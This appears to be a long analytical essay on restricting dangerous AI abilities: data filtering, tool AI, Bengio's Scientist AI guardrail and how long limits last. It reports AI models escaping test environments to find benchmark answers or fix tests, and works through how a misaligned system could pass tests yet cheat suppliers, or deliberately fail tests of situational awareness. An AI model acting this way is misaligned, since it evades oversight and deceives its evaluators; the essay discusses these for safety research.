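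Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit flaws in real software:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

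Without the cuts, the new training would have raised the score by about 57 points. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Moonshot achieved its stated aim on this test, since DeepSeek's model already scored higher than the released version and lower than the uncut one. But an attacker who switches from K3 to K3.1 Pro still gets a far better hacking tool.

The cuts may have had so little effect partly because they came late in training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with much more post-training, the training that comes after a model first learns to predict text. If K3's earlier training data included material about hacking, removing such material later would not have erased what the model had learned from it. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the beginning, so Moonshot's result does not show that their method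 would fail on a large model.

I expect filtering training data to work better in fields that depend on laboratory findings than in fields like hacking, which depend more on general programming skill. To find a security flaw, a model has to read code closely, guess how the program will handle an odd input, try it, and keep going when the guess is wrong. Programmers do much the same when they look for ordinary bugs. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5. A model that good at programming can work out a lot about hacking without having practised it, but it can't work out the result of an obscure virology experiment in the same way.

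Outside tests confirm how fast the models' general capability rose. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government institutes found K3 well behind the leading American models at hacking. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June, on three cyber ranges, which are practice networks for simulated attacks. It was the first open-weight model to do so, although neither model completed the hardest range.

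Restricting one area therefore achieves less when general ability is rising quickly. A loss of 9.5 points would be substantial if scores were otherwise flat, but it is small compared with a rise of 57. To keep hacking ability at K3's level, Moonshot would probably have had to give up much of the programming improvement its customers wanted.

Hacking skill matters for both misuse and loss of control, because criminals can use it and so can a system trying to escape a restricted environment. Constantin reports that in August K3 escaped from a test environment to look for a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot's scores do not show whether the cuts made K3.1 Pro less able to do the same.

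### Withholding knowledge of training and testing

Situational awareness differs from other targets of restriction because withholding it does almost nothing to prevent misuse. A criminal already knows that the model is a model and can tell it whatever it needs to know. The hope is that a system with bad goals could not plan around tests it did not know about.

Suppose a badly aligned purchasing system can cheat a supplier. It gains 10 points if the situation is real and loses 90 if the situation is a test, because the developers will then retrain it. If it thinks the chance of a test is p, cheating is worth

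10(1 − p) − 90p = 10 − 100p,

so it cheats only when p is below 10%. A system that knows what tests look like might put p at 95% during a test and 1% in real use. It would pass every test and then cheat real suppliers. A system that cannot tell the two apart has the same p in both. If p is 50%, it behaves well everywhere. If it has never heard of tests and p is zero, it cheats during the test and the developers find out. Either outcome is better than the first.

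DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro treats a lack of situational awareness as enough on its own to rule out severe harm from scheming. But the case relies on the model not having developed that awareness yet, rather than on developers deliberately preventing it.

Rathi and Radford suggest filtering text about alignment and evaluation out of training data, including descriptions of chain-of-thought monitoring and of honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave. Without the Vending-Bench paper in its training data, for example, Claude Fable 5.2 would have had to recognise that test from the situation alone. There is little direct evidence on this kind of filtering. Rathi and Radford expect their results on other subjects to carry over, but they did not test this.

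A model that has not read about AI training may still work out its situation from other sources. It may notice that a simulated supplier replies too quickly or goes bankrupt at a suspiciously convenient moment. Reinforcement learning also exposes a model to thousands of artificial tasks, and it can learn what they have in common. A model with internet access can look things up, as K3 did when it searched for a benchmark's answers. A company's instructions to its purchasing system will usually reveal that it is an AI, what tools it has and who checks its work, because it needs this information to do its job.

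Text about AI would also be hard to filter. Medical writing has a distinctive vocabulary, but words used to discuss AI, such as "test", "training" and "reward", also appear in articles about schools, sport and dogs. AI is now discussed in news, fiction and everyday conversation, so a filter strict enough to catch most of this text would delete a lot of useful material.

Filtering also may not make a model less inclined to deceive. Other researchers have found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than models that had seen it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but not on general tendencies, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. If they are right, filtering could keep a model from learning how a particular monitor works without making it less willing to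 mislead people.

Withholding self-knowledge would also interfere with some alignment methods, because a developer cannot easily teach a model what kind of AI it should be while keeping it unaware that it is an AI. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, reduced blackmail partly by training models on documents about Claude's constitution.

A more modest aim would be to let a model know that it is an AI and that developers test it, but not how. Developers could filter papers that describe particular tests and monitors out of the training data, and keep new ones unpublished. However, outside researchers could not check or learn from unpublished tests, and the secrecy would protect only against models that cannot recognise a test for themselves.

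It would also be difficult to tell whether these methods had worked. A model that has lost its medical knowledge fails a medical exam, and developers can train it on similar questions to check that it isn't failing on purpose. But a model that is aware of its situation may recognise a test of situational awareness and have a reason to fail it. Training it on similar questions would then teach it what the developers were trying to withhold.

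## Keeping the understanding and removing the goals

Withholding facts from a system becomes less effective as the system gets better at inferring them. Another proposal is to leave the system's knowledge and reasoning unrestricted but remove its pursuit of goals. In Carlsmith's terms, such a system would keep its advanced capability and strategic awareness but lose agentic planning. The theorems about world models don't rule this out, since they prove that a capable agent must contain a model of its environment, not that any system with such a model must be an agent.

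### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell did not recommend donating to the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of his objections was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely results and the alternatives, and a person decides what to do.

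Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes for distance and traffic and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The program has no reason to trick the driver, because it isn't trying to get anyone to go anywhere. Karnofsky thought nearly all software could work this way. He expected a highly intelligent tool to be much safer than an agent, and thought it could help people work out how to build a safe agent.

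Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's theories about safe agents, so the answer was to stop such people from launching an agent. His proposal therefore also requires some restraint on development.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied that displaying a plan is harder than it sounds. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people can't confirm this by looking at the sequence. Developers might therefore program the tool to choose explanations that leave people with accurate beliefs, but it would then be choosing its words for their effect on people. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers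 that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient then commits suicide, which makes the forecast correct and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that a lot of software acts without human approval. Cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, because the drawbacks of requiring approval would outweigh the benefits. He argued that tool AI was not obviously the best idea, though he did not call it a bad one, and that building it safely would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent.

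*Tools want to become agents* raises another difficulty. The best plan for reaching a goal uses all the user's resources, and the most powerful of these may be the tool itself. If a company asks how to cut its purchasing costs, an accurate answer might be "connect this program to the ordering system and let it run". This can happen even if the tool has no wish to act, as long as it plans well and the user follows its advice.

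### Why companies build agents anyway

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons to expect agents to outcompete tools. Agents are worth more money, because nobody has to approve and carry out each step. They also become more intelligent, because they can learn which information to look for and which calculations are worth making.

The essay predates ChatGPT, and events since then support the first reason. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measured how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

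Gwern was right that developers would build agents and that agents would become valuable. But the index doesn't compare agents with tools, because it doesn't measure what a freelancer could do with an equally intelligent tool. Even Claude Fable 5.2 fell short of the professional standard on most projects, so a person who checked and corrected its work would still add a lot.

Evidence on the second reason is mixed. Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o and o1 suggests that reinforcement learning adds a lot of ability, while Pachocki attributes most of a model's intelligence to learning to predict data. If Pachocki is right, a system that only predicts could have most of the understanding people want.

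To build a reliable tool, developers would still need a training method that does not produce goals as a side effect. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they cannot get a docile tool just by wanting one, because AIs tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective. For example, OpenAI's o1 once broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

### The Scientist AI

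Yoshua Bengio, who founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero, is trying to develop such a method. LawZero says agency has three pillars, each a matter of degree: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (how far it steers towards particular outcomes) and intelligence (how well it understands and predicts). A weather model, for example, can predict the weather quite well, but it isn't directed at producing any particular weather and has no way to do so. LawZero wants to limit affordances and goal-directedness while making intelligence as great as possible.

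*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls the proposed system Scientist AI and gives it two parts. A world model proposes theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions with probabilities. Suppose one supplier has delivered late for three winters. The world model might propose three theories, and the inference machine would weigh them:

| Theory | Probability that it is true | Chance of a late delivery next January if it is |
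|---|---|---|
| Snow closes the supplier's road | 50% | 80% |
| The supplier is short of staff in winter | 30% | 60% |
| Larger customers happened to come first | 20% | 20% |

The answer is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 62%. A system that adopted only the most likely theory would give 80%, which is overconfident.

Scientists could use such a system to develop hypotheses and design experiments, and AI researchers could use it to help build safer superintelligence. It could also serve as a guardrail for an ordinary agent. Before the agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates how likely the action is to cause harm, and a simple rule blocks the action if the estimate is too high. For example, if a purchasing agent drafts an email with an invented price history, the guardrail only has to predict the effects of sending it.

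### Learning what people say without believing it

*AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) reported in January that new research had made Bengio more optimistic "by a big margin". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), published in July, gives the mathematics behind this research. It argues that developers could train a very capable predictor that almost certainly has no dangerous goals of its own.

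People protect themselves and sometimes lie, so a model that learns to imitate human text may learn to do the same. Reinforcement learning may then teach it to please the people who rate its answers. Bengio and colleagues think both stages can produce goals that nobody chose.

Their remedy begins by labelling measurements, program outputs and proved theorems in the data as facts, and almost everything else as something that somebody said, with the speaker, place and date. A flat-Earth society's claim that the ground is constantly accelerating upwards would enter the data only as a statement the society made in 2025. Whenever the predictor learned from such a statement, a component called the Explainer would have to propose that the claim is true as one possible explanation for why it was made. Another might be the speaker's motives. The predictor would then give each explanation a probability.

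For example, a supplier's brochure might say that its pumps last five years. Suppose the predictor starts by giving this a 50% chance. Suppliers whose pumps do last that long always say so, and 80% of the others say so too. The probability that the claim is true is then

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 56%.

The brochure has barely changed the estimate, because most suppliers would have printed the same claim whether or not it was true. If an independent laboratory that is right nine times out of ten confirms the claim, the probability rises to about 92%. A model that only imitated brochures would write "five years" in either case.

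In general, the predictor should approach

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

the probability that y is true given x, for someone who started with the broad prior beliefs P₀ and then took account of all n records in the data Dₙ. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it reports this probability whatever the effect of doing so. An honest predictor can still be wrong, because the data may be poor or the computing power too limited.

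They expect the predictor to be accurate partly because one fact can efficiently explain many statements. A fact about a pump can explain what customers, engineers and rivals all say about it, whereas a model without that fact has to account for each remark separately. They also prove that confident mistakes become rare with enough training. A confident mistake could be, for example, giving a statement more than a 95% chance of being true when the evidence supports less than 90%.

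The proof is a few lines long because it assumes that the predictor approaches Pₙ on the questions people ask. That assumption and the labelling both need testing. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for the labelling but no finished algorithm.

Most of the facts known with certainty would come from mathematics, programs and science, while many of the questions people care about concern politics or psychology. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that these facts mainly teach the system the format for stating how things are, which it can then use on other subjects. If the system does this poorly on those subjects, he expects it to give hesitant answers rather than confident falsehoods, but nobody has yet shown that it would.

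### A forecast that makes itself true

Even a system that only answers questions can change the world through its answers. For example, a supplier's customers might read the system's forecasts. If they read that the supplier will probably go bankrupt, they leave, and the supplier almost always goes bankrupt. Otherwise they stay, and it usually survives.

| Published chance of bankruptcy | Chance of bankruptcy after publication | Average squared error |
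|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.01 |

The squared error is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where bankruptcy counts as 1 and survival as 0. Both forecasts are correct once published, but the second has a much smaller error. If developers published forecasts, waited for the results and rewarded the predictor for low error, it would learn to forecast 99%, ruining the supplier. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a system rewarded for its future accuracy might gain by killing everyone, because the world would then be easier to predict.

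To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues require consequence invariance, which means that training must not reward, penalise or select a predictor for what happens when people act on its answers. The predictor learns which events follow from which using data fixed before training starts. It should answer "10%" when asked how likely the supplier is to go bankrupt if the company publishes 10%, and "99%" if the company publishes 99%. Training rewards both answers equally because both are right. It gives no credit for the supplier surviving or failing, or for the outcome being easy to predict.

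Someone must still choose which forecast to publish. A forecast q is consistent if

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)),

where Q is the predictor and "do" means that somebody deliberately publishes q. Here both 10% and 99% qualify. A separate program, the scaffold, would choose between them by a written rule, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm, or would publish nothing. The design therefore moves the choice out of a neural network and into code that people can inspect. The whole system still has the goal of avoiding harm, but someone has written that goal down.

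Consequence invariance would also forbid some ordinary business practices. A company couldn't keep whichever version of the predictor its customers liked best, or whichever made the smallest errors after release. It could still record what happened and add those records to the data for a later training run.

Bengio and colleagues also define the condition mathematically. Roughly, if two futures look equally likely given the past, developers should be able to swap them throughout the model without changing how training treats it. In one of their examples, a marker moves left or right along a number line, and the published forecast influences its direction. A predictor with this symmetry can't steer the marker towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally strongly towards −5 on the other side of zero. But it could steer the marker towards zero, which is its own mirror image.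 The symmetry therefore rules out many goals but not all. It is also difficult to verify from a predictor's answers alone.

### The safety bound

A dangerous predictor might still arise by accident, even if training doesn't reward one. The paper's main theorem puts an upper bound on the chance of this when the predictor operates behind a guardrail.

The guardrail compares the predicted chance of harm if the system releases an answer with the chance if it doesn't. It converts each chance, p, to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold. If an answer would raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, the log-odds would rise by about 0.69, so a threshold of 0.5 would block it.

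A predictor counts as dangerous if its answers still raise the log-odds of a particular harm above a separate limit over the whole period of use. The theorem states that at every step of training,

probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues define R by sorting all possible predictors into bands with similar training losses. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. If C were a trillion with the same R, the bound would be 1, which would not limit the probability at all.

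Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a chatbot could gradually damage the mental health of 100 users only if the guardrail misjudged 100 important messages to each of them. If each misjudgement had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They expect C to be small because no direct training signal points towards the dangerous predictors.

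The 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ figure offers little reassurance because it assumes that the 10,000 misjudgements are independent, whereas a predictor with a hidden goal would make them all for the same reason. Such a goal could arise far more often than the figure implies among predictors with similar losses. Bengio and colleagues call the figure illustrative, and their theorem does not assume independence, but neither R nor C can be calculated in practice. Researchers could show that R is large by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but finding none would not prove that R is small.

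The theorem is therefore a precise statement of what developers would have to show. The full safety argument needs all of the following to be true:

- Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of training loss.
- Training does not greatly increase their share.
- Nothing in training depends on the consequences of the predictor's answers.
- Nobody has arranged the data or the prior beliefs to produce a harmful predictor.
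- A perfectly honest predictor behind the same guardrail would be safe enough.

Even the last condition could fail. A hundred answers that each raise the log-odds by 0.01 would all pass a threshold of 0.5, but together they could raise the log-odds by 1. Developers might need a risk budget for the whole period of use, which Bengio and colleagues leave for later work. The guardrail also relies on silence being the safe choice, which may be false in an emergency.

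The theorem does not cover harm from a single unintended mistake. CrowdStrike's faulty update caused harm without a coordinated series of errors, and a Scientist AI that wrongly approved a similar update could cause comparable harm.

### Hidden beliefs, cost and misuse

A predictor might know something that it doesn't report, and researchers call the problem of getting at such knowledge eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Scientist AI addresses part of this problem by building its longer explanations from statements in ordinary language. The predictor gives each statement a probability, and training penalises explanations whose probabilities don't fit together. Beliefs that the network cannot put into words could still stay hidden. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie, and that this is enough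 for safety. That depends on the theorem's conditions, which are supposed to make it unlikely that a hidden process would distort the guardrail's answers.

Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours in April, reports that critics doubt the approach would be so technically solid in practice. They also worry that Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter, because the best models are advancing so quickly and cost so much to match.

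Bengio expects training costs to be similar to those of an ordinary model, since only the data format and training objective change. But a company that used Scientist AI to monitor an existing agent would need to train both, which he agrees would roughly double the computing cost if the two were equally capable. A specialised guardrail might need less computing. By April, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and hoped for hundreds of millions from governments, but a full-scale model would cost billions.

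LawZero therefore plans to start with two cheaper experiments. In one, it would train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare their honesty and ability with those of ordinary models of the same size. In the other, it would train large existing models further with the new method. The second approach could produce a competitive model soonest, but it has no guarantee because the mathematical argument covers only models trained from scratch. The loss of ability is also hard to measure. LawZero found that most open-weight models do worse on benchmarks after a little extra training of any kind, probably because their developers had tuned them to those benchmarks.

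Bengio thinks the new method might make models more capable, because it trains them to find causal explanations that still hold when circumstances change. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would presumably invest more in the method if it made models more capable. Bengio answered that the companies were absorbed in short-term competition and that he had not yet published the mathematics. Neither reply is evidence that the method works better, but the small-model experiments could provide some.

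Wiblin also explained why many safety researchers prefer to improve existing models. If patching today's systems cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to 10%, it removes four times as much risk as a perfect method that later eliminates the last 10%. Bengio wants society to fund both, and sees an early guardrail as a way to gain time for the full design. This is reasonable as long as the guardrail is ready before companies rely on untrusted agents to design the next generation of AI.

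Misuse is a more basic limitation, because an accurate answer about how to make a pathogen is more dangerous than an inaccurate one. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the July paper, describes accuracy and safety as reinforcing each other, which may be true of deception but isn't true here. Scientist AI keeps the dangerous knowledge that filtering training data tries to remove, and relies on the guardrail to withhold it. Anyone who obtained the parameters could run the model without the guardrail.

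Bengio accepts this. He told 80,000 Hours that someone could remove the guardrail or simply tell the AI to "fend for yourself". He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably a greater danger than accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a technical way to prevent loss of control. So he also wants countries to agree to build advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate one another.

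### Turning the predictor into an agent

Businesses want agents, and Bengio said in the April interview that he plans to build one for them. For each possible action, the system would use its predictor to estimate the probability of achieving both the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose an action for which that probability is high. Critics had earlier cited this method to argue that a predictor was too easy to turn into an agent. Bengio now intends to use it while keeping the predictor's guarantees.

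The more plans a system searches through, the more likely it is to find a harmful one that the guardrail wrongly passes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 1,000. If the system considered 5,000 harmful plans, and the guardrail's mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one got through would be over 99%. If the harmful plans also served the user's goal best, the system would tend to choose one that had got through, even though nobody had trained it to deceive the guardrail.

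Bengio proposes training the planner and the guardrail together, as two uses of the same network. Developers would then keep the planner out of areas where the guardrail's predictions are uncertain. The guardrail would estimate its own uncertainty, so it could reject a plan with a 1% predicted chance of harm if the true figure might be 30%. This should help when the guardrail detects its own uncertainty, but not when it is confidently wrong. Bengio says that similar mathematics gives the agent similar guarantees, but the July paper does not cover agents, and LawZero describes them as a subject of current research.

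Building such an agent would remove most of the original restriction. The agent would have affordances, because it acts, and goal-directedness, because it chooses actions to reach a goal. If the goal were distant enough, the agent would fit the definition of a long-term planning agent in the *Science* article that Bengio wrote with Cohen. In Karnofsky's terms, the program would carry out the best action instead of displaying it.

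The remaining restriction would be on where the agent's goals come from. Users would state them openly, and training would not add others through rewards. If that worked, it would remove an important source of hidden goals, but the agent's safety would depend on alignment rather than on an inability to pursue goals. The safety goal would have to rule out plans such as breaking into a supplier's website to get cheaper parts, and the guardrail would have to detect such plans. A company that wanted to keep the original restriction would have to let its staff choose which actions to take and accept slower work, which Gwern expected to be outcompeted by agents.

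## How long limits last and whether risk falls meanwhile

A limit on one system protects the world only until somebody builds an equally capable system without the limit. How long that takes depends mainly on how far behind the other developers are.

### The gap between developers

Open-weight models are a good measure of how long limits last, because anyone can download one and remove its safeguards. Once such a model has a dangerous ability, no company or government can take it back. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found, for each major open-weight model, the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

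The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release, and Kimi K3 was 95. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so their real lead may be longer.

Most other measurements give a larger gap. Epoch AI found an average of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months for the length of task a model can handle. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train a model towards a public test, even by accident. The gap isn't clearly shrinking.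 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, puts it at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

In hacking, AISI found that GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model it had tested by June, was about four months behind on short tasks and seven on practice networks. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the next version, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in October. K3.1 Pro later matched Claude Mythos 5 on practice networks, which implies a gap of about five months.

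### Falling costs

An ability also spreads as it becomes cheaper to use. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell 13-fold a year on average. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

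The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new, by about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium for it. They also warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice.

These are the costs of running a model, not of training one, so they show how soon many people can afford an ability once somebody has built it. Suppose planning a cyberattack with AI costs $100,000 when the ability is new. At the average rate of decline, it would cost about $7,700 a year later and $590 after two years. A restriction that keeps the ability out of every model for two years prevents both the expensive early uses and the cheaper ones that would have followed.

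### One developer, all the leading ones, or a law

The leading developer might work out how to build a system that can run a hacking campaign for months without help, and decide not to build it. If no other developer holds back, its nearest rivals with closed models may need only weeks to build one. The open-weight figures give only a rough upper limit on that gap.

If all the leading closed developers hold back, an open-weight developer outside their agreement could build the system in perhaps three to seven months. It might take longer because followers would have fewer of the leaders' products to learn from. A law that also binds the followers could make the limit last for years. The remaining danger would come from secret projects and countries that refuse to join.

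This assumes that the rival starts from its own model. If a developer publishes a model with one ability missing, an attacker only has to restore that ability. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtered models resisted retraining that lasted only about 17 hours, far shorter than a gap of several months.

### What defenders did with five months

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a real case of one developer holding back. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic left that ability in the model but restricted who could use it, which limited access rather than capability. Trusted defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

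About five months later, the Chinese company Zhipu AI had an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, that could also build complete attacks. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

Finding a flaw protects people only after they install the fix, and the fix can show an attacker where the flaw is. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Five months is enough to find thousands of flaws but may not be enough to update the computers of every hospital and power company.

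October also brought a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert treats it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He also thinks that more people and money are now going into repairs, and that the strain on emergency responders suggests the system is working. The disclosures are ambiguous evidence, since defenders who report a flaw also help to close it. The head start probably reduced the danger, because attackers would otherwise have had the same tools while those 10,000 flaws were still unknown. Nobody can say by how much without knowing what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April.

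### When agents do the research

The gaps measured so far come from a period when people did most AI research, and that is changing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to its agents. In October 2026, the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied greatly by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

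OpenAI's earlier post *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that by mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. People still set the priorities, and they had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warns that research as a whole won't speed up as much as these figures suggest, because the tasks that agents can't do become the bottleneck, and computing power may become one too.

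METR tried to estimate how much AI was speeding up R&D at Anthropic, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. Over 11 weeks, a small team examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the speedup to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if they include other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this.

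If the leaders really have doubled their pace, a follower that stays three months behind is missing what used to be six months of progress, so the difference in ability can grow while the gap in months stays the same. That helps a leader that restricts one ability and uses strong models for everything else. But a leader that stops using its best model for research, as Amodei's proposed wait requires, gives up some of the speed that its rivals keep.

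Agents can do safety research too, so each month of delay might allow more of it than it once did. But much of the evidence that agents speed up research comes from tasks with clear answers. Some of the hardest safety questions don't have answers anyone can readily check, such as whether a model's good behaviour will carry over to a situation too dangerous to test. Agents may therefore speed up the development of dangerous abilities more than the work of controlling them.

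### How governments could lose the option

A law can outlast the gaps between companies only if governments can enforce it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines what could take that ability away. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and starts from the institute's draft treaty, which would limit training compute and monitor chips. Barnett sorts the threats into four groups and rates how hard each would be to undo.

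| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | | Losing track of existing chips, or of new production | Tricks that defeat the monitoring of chips |
| Limits on training | Better algorithms; new types of AI that need much less computing | Training spread across many small sites; failure of a ban on research | |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive and spread without people | | |
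| Politics | | Dependence on AI; wars and shifts in power between countries | Lobbying by AI companies; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Better algorithms weaken a limit on training compute even if everyone obeys it. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, governments would have to lower the draft treaty's threshold by a factor of 3³ = 27 over three years to keep the permitted level of ability constant. At the fastest rate, they would have to lower it by a factor of 60³ = 216,000, to far below the amount of compute that the treaty lets developers use without restriction.

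Estimates of how long a pause could last also depend on which rate is used. At the rate Carlsmith cites, about 2.8-fold a year and just below the bottom of the range, a secret project with a hundredth of the leaders' computing power would take about four and a half years to catch up. At 60-fold a year, it would take 13 or 14 months. Progress would probably slow if the large developers stopped, so the fastest rate is a pessimistic guide to a pause, but the estimates disagree too much to plan around any one of them.

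Training a dangerous model is hard to undo because developers can't prove they have deleted it. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips and leaves many copies of the model on different machines. But the finished model can run on a few chips, and the largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A government that promised to destroy such a model could keep a copy, and its rivals would know that. Barnett therefore thinks preventing the training is much easier than controlling the model's use afterwards.

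Barnett counts a model as dangerous if somebody could modify it to cause a catastrophe, or to help build a system that could. By that definition, a model that lacks a dangerous ability still counts as dangerous if the ability is easy to restore. So a law that exempts restricted models needs a standard for tamper resistance and can't rely on tests of what the model does at release.

The ratings in the table are judgements by an institute that supports a halt, but some of the facts behind them are fairly clear. A small number of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and most of the computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, so governments could still track most of it, though the number of chips elsewhere is growing. Barnett also points out that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training which abilities a model will have, so governments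 might miss the last chance to act without noticing. He recommends acting early on measures that don't themselves halt anything, such as tracking chips, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and developing ways to tell from outside whether a chip is training a model or running one.

### Overhang

Even a limit that holds can do harm if it leaves an overhang, which is unused potential that can build up in chips, algorithms and how people use AI.

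Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and a three-year halt forbids larger training runs. The first run after the halt could be eight times as large as the last one before it. Without the halt, developers would first have carried out runs two and four times as large, and could have tested their safeguards on each.

Some evidence from OpenAI suggests that when one model is restricted, much of its computing power can shift to others. On 7 August, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure research environments after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, while the amount assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Those figures imply that for every 100 chips assigned at the start, Astra-class models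 went from about 25 to 10 and other models from about 75 to 87.

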